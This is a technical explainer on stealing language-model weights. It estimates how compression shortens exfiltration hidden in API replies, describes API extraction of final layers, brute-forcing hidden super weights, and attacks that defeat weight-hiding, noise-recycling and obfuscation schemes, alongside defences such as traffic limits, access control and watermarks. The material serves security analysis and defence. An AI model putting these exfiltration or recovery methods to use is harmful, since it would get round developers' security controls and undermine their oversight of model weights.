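The program now does three calculations on randomised inputs. The chance that any of them goes wrong is at most 45%, so the result is right more than half the time, and a majority vote over many values of $u$ makes errors rare. Corrupting the answer for one particular pair doesn't help an attacker, because the program almost never receives that pair.

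The same approach provably removes even undetectable backdoors from models, but only if the correct answers follow a simple known pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The defence asks the model random questions and combines its answers to work out the answer to the original question. There is no known way to do this when the answer is an essay or a computer program.

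## Does a thief need to copy the whole model?

A thief needs some version of nearly every weight, but together these versions can take up far less space than the original file. The critical weights make almost no difference to how much data the thief must transfer.

### What the critical weights are worth alone

Llama-7B's super weight takes up two bytes, and its location takes about four more, because the model's down projections have roughly 1.4 billion positions. Apple's longest published list of super weights, for Phi-3-mini, has six values that total 12 bytes. That is far too little space to hold a language model's knowledge of grammar, geography or programming. A thief would learn little even from the exact value, since Llama-7B worked about as well when Yu and colleagues halved or tripled its super weight.

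*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that nearly matches the situation of a thief who has only these weights. The researchers used the design of Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, but started from random weights and trained on about a billion tokens. The resulting model scored 25.6% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Adding a few correct weights would hardly have helped, because a super weight only matters if the rest of the model produces the enormous number that it multiplies.

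### Compression for someone who can wait

Compression does reduce how much data a thief has to move. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the unencrypted weights there. The attacker is off-site, so the weights have to leave over the network. The defender limits outgoing traffic to roughly what customers need and checks that it has the expected form, so the attacker has to hide pieces of the file inside ordinary-looking replies to accounts they control, and finish before anyone notices.

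Developers who compress a model usually want to run it straight from the compressed file, so unpacking has to be nearly instant. A thief can accept much slower unpacking and, once the file is on their own machines, can spend days retraining the model to repair the damage from compression.

The compression method in the paper splits each matrix into small groups of weights and replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list of typical groups, so the file stores only the entry's number. For illustration, if a group had eight weights and the list had 256 entries, that number would take eight bits, or one bit per weight. The method then compresses the remaining error in the same way, up to four times, and gives each group a scale factor.

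The table shows what this did to Qwen2-1.5B after retraining on about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the number Alibaba used to train it. The perplexities are calculated from the losses the paper reports on C4. AQLM is a leading method for models that must run directly from the compressed file.

| Bits per parameter | MMLU | Perplexity on C4 | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5% | 27 | – |
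| 2.03 | 55.5% | 28 | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 54.9% | 40 | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 48.4% | 72 | 24.1% |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the model is about 14 times smaller than at 16 bits. It lost only 1.6 points on MMLU, but its perplexity rose by half, so Brown and colleagues are wrong to describe it as 16 times smaller with no loss of performance. The retraining can't have caused the rise, because the 2.03-bit version went through the same retraining and its perplexity barely changed. A thief who took the 1.15-bit version would get a model that does nearly as well on exams as the original but predicts ordinary text noticeably worse.

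The larger Qwen2-7B did less well. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3.01 bits, 61.2% at 2.26 bits and 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. AQLM did about as well at the two higher bit widths and clearly worse at the lowest (34.0%). Brown and colleagues retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as they used for the smaller one, so more retraining might have recovered more. The evidence that a model still works at around one bit per parameter comes from one small model.

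### The claim about 0.1 bits

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter, 160 times smaller than at 16 bits. They base this on the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low. They did not run the compressed model.

There are good reasons to doubt it. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, information theory sets a floor on the average squared error $D$ of any method that uses $R$ bits per weight:

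$$D \ge \sigma^2 \, 2^{-2R}$$

At 0.1 bits per weight, the floor on the error is 87% of the variance, so the compressed file would preserve almost nothing. Real weights have some structure, so their error can be lower than this, but a much lower error would be remarkable. The error may look small simply because the weights are small, as they tend to be in wider models. The paper doesn't mention correcting for this.

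Weight error is a poor guide to whether a model works. Zeroing Llama-7B's super weight barely changes the average error, but makes the model write gibberish. The minimum error at 1.15 bits is about 20% of the variance, yet Qwen2-1.5B recovered well from compression at that level. Only running and testing the unpacked model would show whether Llama-3-70B still works.

### How many days it takes

To estimate how long the attack takes, Brown and colleagues use the formula

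$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

Here $T$ is the time in days, $M$ is the size of the model in bits, and $c$ is the compressed size divided by the original size, so compressing from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 gives $c = 0.072$. $E$ is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, $N$ is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and $s$ is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the defender catches the attacker with probability $p$ each day, the theft succeeds with probability $(1-p)^T$.

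Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, the size they assume for GPT-4. They allow the attacker at most 200,000 accounts and a tenth of the output. The table applies the formula with both at their maximum. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Daily output per account | At 16 bits | At 1.15 bits | At 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 431 days | 188 days |
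| One image | 118 days | 8.5 days | 3.7 days |
| 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 10 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |

The paper's calculations use the last column, although 0.5 bits is slightly beyond the strongest compression it tested. At that tested limit, Qwen2-1.5B lost eight points on MMLU. The headline claim that compression turns months into days fits the row with one image. For a service that sends only text, the theft still takes more than half a year, and for one that streams video, it is quick even without compression. The time a theft takes can therefore depend more on the kind of output a company sells than on how far its model compresses.

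The paper assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, compression to 0.5 bits raises the chance of successful theft through the text-only service from about 0.25% to 83%. The detection rate is a guess, and it stays the same however active the attacker is, though hiding data in the traffic of 200,000 accounts every day would presumably attract more attention than using a hundred.

The same formula works for a one-trillion-parameter model. At 16 bits per parameter the file is 2 terabytes, and at 1.15 bits it is about 144 gigabytes. If the company's limits let the thief secretly send out 10 gigabytes a day, the full file takes 200 days and the compressed one a little over 14. With a 1% daily chance of detection, compressing the file raises the thief's chance of finishing from 13% to 87%.

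Many developers already store their models with fewer than 16 bits per parameter, which leaves a thief less to gain from compressing them. Kimi K3's file has about 4.5 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it about four times smaller, compared with 14 times for a 16-bit model. It is also unclear whether a model trained to tolerate 4-bit storage would withstand further compression as well as Qwen2-1.5B withstood its first.

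### Do super weights make a model easier to compress?

They do, a little. A simple way to quantize a block of weights is to divide the range between its smallest and largest value into equal steps and round each weight to the nearest one. With $N$ bits, the step is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max - \min}{2^N - 1}$$

A single outlier can make the rounding much coarser. Suppose that the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With four bits, the rounded values are about 0.013 apart. If the block also contains one weight of 2, the gap grows to 0.14, and each ordinary weight rounds to one of only two values.

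To avoid this, Yu and colleagues first cut the outliers down to a moderate size, then rounded the whole block and finally restored the super weight to its exact value. They tested 4-bit storage with blocks from 128 × 128 to 1,024 × 1,024 weights. Accuracy fell as the blocks grew, but it fell less with this method than with plain rounding in both Llama-7B and Mistral-7B.

Apple presents this as a route to better compression ratios. Larger blocks save space because each block has to store its own range, but the saving is small for a thief. If each block needs two extra 16-bit numbers, blocks of 128 weights, a common choice, add 0.25 bits per weight, while very large blocks add practically nothing. Switching from the former to the latter saves 31 gigabytes out of about 530 on a trillion-parameter model. Moving from 128 × 128 to 1,024 × 1,024 blocks saves only about a quarter of a gigabyte, because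 128 × 128 blocks already have very little overhead.

Yu and colleagues exempted the super activation from 8-bit rounding in three Llama models and got between 71% and 83% of the improvement that SmoothQuant gets by rescaling every channel. This doesn't help a thief, because the weight file contains no activations.

Yu and colleagues tested storing weights at four bits, so it is unclear whether keeping super weights exact still helps at around one bit. A thief could certainly keep them exact, since they take up only a few bytes. But Brown and colleagues describe no special treatment of super weights in the method that recovered Qwen2-1.5B, so retraining may repair any damage that compression does to them. That would fit with the finding that Llama-7B tolerates changes in its super weight's value. Or Qwen2-1.5B may have no single weight that matters so much.

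In an appendix, Brown and colleagues describe another option, keeping the largest 1% of weights exact and compressing the rest heavily, but they give no results. The exact values would add 0.16 bits per parameter, and recording their positions would add about 0.08 more, so a 1.15-bit file would grow by a fifth. Size is also a doubtful way to choose which weights to keep exact. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleting the largest down-projection weights of five models did almost no harm. A thief would do better to look for activation spikes, as Apple did.

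### Recovering the last layer through an API

Two kinds of theft can be worthwhile without copying the whole model. One doesn't require breaking in. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that paying customers could recover the final layer of several closed models by sending ordinary requests through an API, the interface that lets other programs use the model.

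For a prompt $p$, the final layer multiplies the model's last internal vector $g(p)$ by a matrix $W$ to get the token scores:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

In LLaMA-7B, the vector has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Because the 32,000 scores depend on only 4,096 numbers, every list of scores the model can produce lies in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Once someone has collected about 4,096 lists from different prompts, each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent lists gives the width of the model, and the space they span gives the matrix.

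The recovery is never quite complete. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W g(p) = (WG)\,\big(G^{-1}g(p)\big)$$

so a model with final layer $WG$ and a matching change further back would produce exactly the same scores. A customer can learn $W$ only up to this unknown $G$. Once the researchers allowed for it, their copies were nearly identical to the originals.

Carlini and colleagues reconstructed full lists of scores, which no commercial API returned, from two API features. One reported the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other, logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for a few hundred dollars and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, but did not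 extract it.

A blog post from the team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes how the companies responded. The researchers warned them in December 2023. After the usual 90 days, Google changed its API to restrict requests that combine the two features, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. The attack is still possible but, according to the paper, about ten times as expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had never offered logit bias and was not vulnerable.

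In LLaMA-7B, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, 2% of the model. The method recovers only this layer, because earlier layers involve non-linear steps that destroy the simple relationship between the scores and the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer, though it reveals how wide the model is, which its developer may want to keep secret.

Later work has found smaller leaks. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues can tell from a single API response which of four number formats a model uses for its scores. GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o used BF16. This reveals only two bits of information, and the format of the scores may differ from that of the stored weights.

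### Stealing only the difference from a public model

The other case where partial theft is worthwhile is when a company has taken an openly published model and trained it further. Anyone can download the original, so a thief needs only the difference between the two models, which can be extremely small.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at mathematics by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. This sounds like another case of a few weights that control a model, but the 13 numbers are not weights of the model. For each matrix $W$, the method makes the change

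$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest patterns already present in $W$, and anyone with the public model can calculate them. The $P_i$ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Only the $v_i$ are trained, and many matrices share them, so changing one $v_i$ shifts nearly every entry in many matrices by a small amount. The $v_i$ are useless without the model they modify.

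The gain from training the 13 numbers depends on which starting score is used. The paper's text reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%, but its results table lists a starting score of 88.2%, taken from other researchers, and a final score of 91.8%. The harder tests are more informative. Averaged over six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, the score rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full training. Training 196 numbers produced 87% of it.

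The method worked well only with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for right answers. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate worked solutions, 13 numbers raised GSM8K accuracy to only 83%. They argue that imitation makes the model learn every detail of the examples, while a reward contains little information, nearly all of it relevant. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same result, and Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

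Twenty-six bytes can't hold new knowledge of mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the base model and that training mostly changed the model's style, for instance by making its solutions longer. This limits what a thief gains by stealing those bytes. The GSM8K training set has only 7,500 problems, which anyone can download, so repeating the training may be easier than stealing the result.

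The changes a company keeps secret are likely to be larger than the tiny update in the experiment. Developers often adjust all the weights in further training, and the difference is then as big as the model, at least before compression. The experiment shows that a tiny update can achieve much of the same effect, but not that a thief could compress an existing large update to that size. Low-rank add-ons are a more common, intermediate case. The smallest ordinary one for Llama-3-8B has about 3 million parameters, or 6 megabytes at 16 bits. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy it out in under a minute.

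A limit on outgoing data can therefore protect a model that a company trained from scratch, but not a small add-on to a public model. Access to the add-on itself needs to be restricted, as it would be for a password.

### Limits on outgoing data

A closed model's size still helps its defender. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them should create unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expected the limits to become tight enough over time that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would struggle to finish copying before being caught.

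Because models can be compressed, such limits must be much tighter than the file size suggests. A company confident of catching an intruder within 30 days must keep hidden data transfers below about 67 gigabytes a day to prevent the theft of a complete 2-terabyte file. For the 144-gigabyte compressed version, the limit is less than 5 gigabytes a day, about one-fourteenth as much.

The company also can't set the limit below what its customers use. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That comes to 3 terabytes a day, which is more than a trillion-parameter model takes up at 16 bits per parameter. So a cap on total traffic isn't enough for a popular service, which also needs to limit how many accounts one attacker can control and how much of each reply can hide data.

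Brown and colleagues mention some ways to do this. Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that companies compress the model's replies before sending them, so that the limit on outgoing traffic can be lower. Rinberg and colleagues have studied checking whether the model would really have produced each reply, which leaves less room for hidden data. A company can also keep its language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, speech and video. The servers with the language model's weights then need to send out only text, and by the estimates in the table, stealing the weights would take years instead of hours.

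Making the weights harder to compress helps much less. Brown and colleagues trained a Qwen model with a penalty on correlations between the rows of its matrices, because similar rows are easier to compress. This raised the compressed size for a given error by 3% to 10%. In the example with 10 gigabytes a day, that would delay the thief by at most a day and a half.

The paper also tests a defence that keeps changing the weights while the thief is copying them. The server regularly rotates the matrices of the attention step without changing the model's output, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. However, some products of these matrices never change, and a thief can use them to convert every piece to a common form. In a test on one layer, this worked after a few dozen training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder. The paper concludes that the attack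 defeats the defence, but the defence may be stronger than that.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Traffic limits protect only the machines behind them. Brown and colleagues leave out the insider who can plug in a drive. Compression hardly helps such a thief, because 2 terabytes already fit on a pocket-sized drive. It also hardly helps a thief who finds a copy of the weights on a forgotten test server with an open internet connection.

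This is why the research organisation RAND gives so much weight to ordinary access control in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can reach them. It also defines five security levels according to the attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

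| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level groups in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Anthropic's May 2025 security measures are closest to SL3. They consist of more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. Anthropic's full report presents them as protection against non-state attackers. A government that makes the theft a priority could probably get around a traffic limit by recruiting an employee or tampering with equipment before it arrives.

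### Tracing a stolen copy

If prevention fails, a developer may want to know which copy leaked. Brown and colleagues recommend a forensic watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that encodes when and where a copy was made. Copies on different servers can have different marks. They spread a 128-bit message over randomly chosen weights in one layer, with extra bits to correct errors, and shaped the changes so that they hardly affect the model's output. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU.

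The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message. But the thief in the same paper first compresses the weights to around one bit each, then retrains on about a billion tokens, some 800 times as many as in that test. Brown and colleagues report no test of the watermark against either the compression or the longer retraining, and say they did not deliberately try to remove it. A thief could also rotate or reorder the weights without changing what the model does, and the owner would have to undo that before reading the watermark.

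Reading it also requires the stolen model's weights. The owner can check these if the thief publishes the model or sells the file, but not if a government or company runs the stolen model only on its own machines.

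## Can a developer protect a model by hiding only its most important weights?

A thief who has the rest of a model's file can almost certainly restore one missing weight, or a handful, so hiding so few is unlikely to protect the model. Llama-7B, for example, writes gibberish without its super weight, and a developer could easily keep that weight's two bytes secret. But withholding them would protect the rest of the 14-gigabyte file only if a thief couldn't restore them.

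### Guessing the missing weight

A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values. A thief who knows which weight is missing can try every value, running the model on a short text each time and keeping the value that gives the lowest perplexity. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, the search takes less than two hours.

The thief doesn't need the hidden weight's exact value. Llama-7B still works with any value from half to three times the original, so guesses spaced a factor of four apart are close enough. Fifteen guesses for each sign cover the normal range of the FP16 format, and the thief can try all 30 in three seconds.

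Hiding the weight's position as well would add little protection. Even if a developer filled the gap with an ordinary-looking number, the enormous input that the super weight multiplies would still appear, because it arises before the weight is applied, and it would reveal one of the two coordinates. The other coordinate is one of 4,096 channels, and trying 30 values in each takes about three and a half hours. The thief could probably skip most of that, because a quarter of Llama-7B's super activation remained after the weight was deleted and would point to the right channel. If the model descends from a public one, the thief can look up the position there, and probably a good enough value too.

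A thief could recover several missing weights without trying every combination. Apple lists six critical weights for Phi-3-mini, which at 16 bits each have $2^{96}$ joint combinations, or about 8 × 10²⁸, far too many to try. The thief could instead search for one weight at a time, keeping the best value for each, which takes at most 6 × 65,536 trials, or 11 hours at the same speed. This works only if a correct value visibly improves the model while the others are still missing. If it doesn't, the thief can train all six together, since one backward pass gives the direction in which to adjust each of them.

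A 96-bit encryption key is far harder to guess than six hidden 16-bit weights, even though both contain the same number of bits. A key with one wrong bit gives output as useless as a key with 50 wrong bits, so an attacker can't tell when a guess is close. A thief guessing the weights can tell, because a model with nearly correct weights almost works, and can use each improvement in the output to guide the next guess.

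A related experiment on an image generator is consistent with these calculations. An older scheme called NNSplitter alters a small number of a model's weights and keeps the true values secret. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used it to hide 2,295 weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose main network has 873 million. The model's CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, fell from 0.267 to 0.187. Fine-tuning on 1,000 samples, which takes about 32 updates, brought the score back to 0.267, so the attackers didn't need to find the original values.

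### Comparing the cost of repair

Most papers on hiding weights begin by showing how badly the stripped model performs. That tells a developer what a thief has before doing any work. What matters more is how much work remains, compared with the cheapest other way to get a model that is just as good:

$$\text{protection} = \frac{\text{cost of repairing the exposed part}}{\text{cost of an equally good model without it}}$$

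The protection can be measured as the compute a thief needs to restore the model from its exposed weights, divided by the compute needed to build an equivalent model without them. A ratio near 1 means the exposed weights save the thief almost no work, while a ratio near 0 means hiding the other weights achieved little, however badly the stripped model performed. For Llama-7B without its super weight, the ratio could be close to 0, because restoring the model takes a few seconds or hours on one GPU, whereas building an equivalent could require training a seven-billion-parameter model.

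Even severe damage can be cheap to repair, as it was for Qwen2-1.5B when Brown and colleagues retrained it after heavy compression.

The bottom of the fraction is not always the cost of training from scratch. A thief may be able to send questions to the protected model and train an imitation on its answers, or download a public model that is nearly as good. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, build the first of these alternatives into a definition. They call a split of a model safe if an attacker who has the exposed part and can query the full model does no better than an attacker who can only query it. (Both attackers have to finish in a time that grows at most polynomially with the model's size.)

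In *TT-SEAL*, Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran a practical version of this comparison on ResNet-18, an image classifier. The attacker had 5,000 labelled images and could query the classifier. They trained a substitute that started from the exposed weights, with random numbers in place of the rest. With an earlier method for choosing which weights to encrypt, about half the weights had to be encrypted before the substitute was no better than one built without any exposed weights.

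The share of weights that must be hidden depends heavily on how the model stores its knowledge. Min and colleagues also compressed ResNet-18 by rewriting its large tables of weights as products of smaller ones. The same method then failed even with more than 90% encrypted, apparently because compression had removed redundancy, so each exposed weight revealed more. Choosing which pieces to encrypt by how strongly the output depends on them worked much better, bringing the substitute to within three percentage points of the target with only 4.89% encrypted. Two other compressed classifiers needed 6.46% and 15.92%.

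All of these are small image classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But even the lowest percentage means hiding about 90,000 of 1.8 million weights, which is far more than one weight in seven billion.

### Three schemes that hide more

Protection schemes for large generative models hide more than single weights. SLIP and LoREnc withhold the strongest patterns in selected matrices. LLA (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) leaves every weight in the file but scrambles the order of the inputs to some of them.

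| Scheme | What stays secret | Damage without it | Recovery attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP (2024) | strongest patterns in selected layers; 2.5% to 8% of Phi-2 in the versions that resisted repair | Phi-2 reduced to random performance | fine-tuning |
| LoREnc (2026) | four strongest patterns in each protected matrix; about 0.2% of Stable Diffusion's main network | perplexity up by 120 in GPT-2 and 8,793 in Llama 3 8B | fine-tuning and reconstruction from several add-ons, both on Stable Diffusion only |
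| LLA (2025) | the order of 256 to 8,192 neurons in one block; 896 to 28,672 key bits | all four language models unusable | searches for the key, with a two-hour limit |

### Withholding the strongest patterns

Any matrix $W$ is a sum of simple patterns, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds and sorts by strength:

$$W = \sum_{j} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

Each term measures how far the input points in the direction $v_j$, multiplies that amount by the strength $\sigma_j$, and outputs the result in the direction $u_j$. In many layers the first few terms are far stronger than the rest. SLIP and LoREnc remove the $k$ strongest terms and release the others.

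Removing a small part of one matrix can severely damage a model. Refael and colleagues removed fewer than ten patterns from one matrix in LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 or GPT-2 Small, and for some types of matrix, perplexity rose from around 10 to thousands. These figures are averages over all of a model's blocks, so a few very sensitive blocks, such as the early one that contains a super weight, might account for much of the rise.

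They then tried to repair Phi-2 by training a low-rank add-on for ten passes over Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Versions that exposed between 92% and 97.5% of the model stayed broken. Exposing more apparently made repair possible, though the sentence that reports this contradicts itself. The test used only one small model and one modest training set, and a determined thief would use more data.

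LoREnc, mostly by Samsung researchers, takes patterns out of the model and puts them in the add-ons that authorised users receive. It keeps part of each add-on as a key in secure hardware. With the key, the model gives the same output as the original. Ahn and colleagues tested repair only on Stable Diffusion. Without the removed patterns, the model's CLIP score was 0.118. One pass over 1,000 samples raised it to 0.159, and one pass over 100,000 raised it to 0.231.

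They describe this as consistently preventing meaningful recovery, but the longer run undid about three quarters of the damage. The true figure may be higher, because the training itself seems to lower the score somewhat. The copy that NNSplitter had protected scored 0.267 with 1,000 samples but only 0.251 with 100,000. Training for more than one pass might also have undone more of the damage.

A more basic problem with removing patterns this way is that much of what is missing can be worked out from what remains. The directions $v_j$ of different patterns are at right angles to each other, so the stripped matrix sends each hidden $v_j$ to zero. If the original matrix was square and had no zero-strength patterns, the stripped matrix sends only the space spanned by the hidden $v_j$ to zero, and anyone can calculate that space. They can calculate the space spanned by the hidden $u_j$ in the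 same way. The only remaining unknown is how the two spaces connect, which takes $k \times k$ numbers to describe.

A square matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 rows and columns, so describing its four strongest patterns takes about 33,000 numbers. By this argument, the exposed part of the matrix reveals all but 16 of them. Rounding would make the recovery less exact, and matrices that are not square leave more numbers to find. Still, a thief could train those few numbers instead of the whole model. Refael and colleagues prove that hiding a single pattern is unsafe because a few queries recover it, so they hide at least two. But the fine-tuning tests of SLIP and LoREnc did not try training only the missing numbers when more patterns were hidden, so they may overstate how well both schemes protect a model.

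### Scrambling the neurons that carry outliers

LLA takes its inspiration from the super weight. It looks for the first block in which very large activations appear, then traces them back through the down projection to the neurons (the intermediate values in the feed-forward block) that cause them. If $O$ is the set of channels with unusually large outputs, each neuron $j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \sum_{i \in O} |W_{ji}|\,\bar{u}_j$$

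where $\bar{u}_j$ is the neuron's average size and $W_{ji}$ the weight that connects it to channel $i$. This is close to Apple's search for a large input that meets a large weight. The neurons with the highest scores go into groups of 16, and a small circuit on the chip shuffles each group according to a secret key. The released weights work only if that shuffle takes place.

Li and colleagues saw that a simple version of this would fail because a thief could switch off one neuron at a time, find the few that matter and test only their possible positions. So LLA first applies a rotation that spreads the outliers evenly over all the protected neurons. Each position then matters about equally, and getting a few right helps little. Strong encryption keys have the same property, which the rotation is meant to give the hidden weights.

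Shuffling the protected neurons worked fairly well against the attacks tested. The attacker could query the unlocked model and used gradient descent to refine a guess at the correct order for up to two hours on one workstation GPU. The best attempts placed 86% of neurons correctly when 256 were protected and 38% when 8,192 were, compared with about 6% for random guessing. In one of the four models, an attack recovered the entire key of an older kind of lock, which flips the signs of neurons instead of shuffling them.

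Two hours is little time to spend on a model that may have cost millions to train. The thief could also ignore the key and retrain the locked block. In the larger of the two models with an ordinary feed-forward block, that block holds about 134 million weights, under 2% of the total, and the rest of the model is intact. Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning around a wrong key can cost more than training from scratch, but they did not test this. They concede that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement that imitates the locked block. They say LLA is less effective on very small models, which lack prominent outliers.

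### Why the traffic needs a disguise

A model still needs its hidden weights to run. Developers usually keep them in a trusted execution environment, but on many devices this secure area is slow and small. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a typical size of 16 to 64 megabytes for TrustZone, the version in Arm chips. A single down-projection matrix in LLaMA-3 8B takes up 112 megabytes. Designers therefore keep the secrets and the steps that need little computation in the secure area, and send the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU, whose memory the device's owner can read.

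Without further precautions, the device's owner can work out the hidden weights from the messages between the secure area and the GPU. Suppose the secure area holds only the super weight. The GPU sends it the large input, 300, and gets back the product, 600. The owner divides 600 by 300 and learns that the weight is 2. Recovering a hidden matrix takes longer, but if $y = Wx$ and the owner records enough different inputs and outputs, they can solve ordinary linear equations for every entry of $W$.

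The standard remedy is to add random noise $r$ to the data before it leaves the secure area and remove the effect afterwards:

$$W(x + r) - Wr = Wx$$

The GPU receives only $x + r$. If the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock and every value of $r$ is equally likely, $x + r$ reveals nothing about $x$.

But the secure area needs to know $Wr$, which takes as much work to calculate as $Wx$, the product it outsources. In SLIP, the trusted server generates the noise and calculates $Wr$ in advance. In a simulation of a simplified model, Refael and colleagues estimated that this left the server with 1.5% of the operations, with 71 milliseconds spent on sending data and 150 on the user's device. If the server uses each piece of noise only once, the 1.5% must exclude the preparation, which takes as much work as the outsourced multiplications.

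Their proof that the exchange reveals nothing holds only if the device follows the protocol and the split is already safe in the sense defined above. The proof covers only the messages, so it doesn't rule out someone repairing the exposed weights.

### Recycled noise

A developer can save work by calculating a few noise vectors and their effects once, then mixing them in random proportions each time. Saini and colleagues found that with ten stored vectors, the secure area needed about 0.7 megabytes per layer of LLaMA-3 8B instead of 224, and 0.23 milliseconds instead of 70.

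The mixtures look random but all lie in a ten-dimensional space, while the data they are supposed to hide has 14,336 dimensions. The attacker in this study controls everything outside the secure area, so they can send it chosen inputs. When the input is zero, the output is pure noise, and slightly more than ten such outputs are enough to determine the whole space the noise can occupy. The attacker can then filter the noise out of every later output, which exposes the secret order in which the scheme has shuffled the weights.

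Saini and colleagues simulated this with a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, a 2024 scheme that locks a model by shuffling its weights. They measured the time on one processor thread.

| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 101 minutes |

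LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, so recovering the whole model at this rate takes between three and four hours. The recovered copy was exact. It scored 82.34% on the GSM8K maths problems, the same as the original, and produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version that paying customers use.

The attack works when the system recycles noise, but not when it shuffles with fresh noise. Saini and colleagues argue that TransLinkGuard would need to recycle noise to run large models at a useful speed, and their measurements support this. With fresh noise, the system was 37 to 55 times slower, and a reply to a 128-token prompt began after 187 seconds instead of 3.6. They also tried two repairs that need less computation, storing more noise vectors and using a random selection of them each time, but these only forced the attacker to collect more answers.

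Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, reuse secrets to detect falsified results from the GPU. They insert test inputs whose answers are already known into the GPU's work. Because these tests are also mixtures of a few stored vectors, an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

### Disguised weights

The weights that the GPU holds need a disguise too, and the cheap ones have a weakness in common. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven published schemes, including NNSplitter, TransLinkGuard, Soter and TSQP. They showed that the disguise in every one of them is a special case of

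$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

$S$ changes a small number of entries, $L$ adds a few patterns, $D$ rescales the columns and $\Pi$ shuffles them. Designers favour these operations because the secure area can undo them quickly. But they do little to hide each column's direction. Rescaling and shuffling don't change it, altering a few entries barely tilts it, and the added patterns affect only a few dimensions.

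Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, builds on this and assumes that the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. It removes the added patterns, matches each disguised column to the most similar column of the public model, and fine-tunes the result on labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the original training set. Against the full combination, it needs at least four differently disguised copies of the same weights. Some schemes regularly change the disguise to stop attackers from accumulating information, but this gives attackers the copies they need.

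Zhou and colleagues report that Collapse extracted accurate copies of models protected by the earlier schemes. They tested BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on classification tasks, and counted a copy as successful if its accuracy was within five percentage points of the original's. These tests don't show how well a stolen copy would generate text. A model trained from scratch would also be a harder target, because the attacker would have no related public model to compare it with.

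Hiding a super weight is an extreme case of $S$ in which only one entry is altered. LoREnc has the form of $L$, since it subtracts a few patterns where other schemes add them. LLA doesn't fit the formula because its rotation mixes neurons together. However, the developer releases the rotation, so someone with a closely related public model could in principle apply the same rotation to it and match the results.

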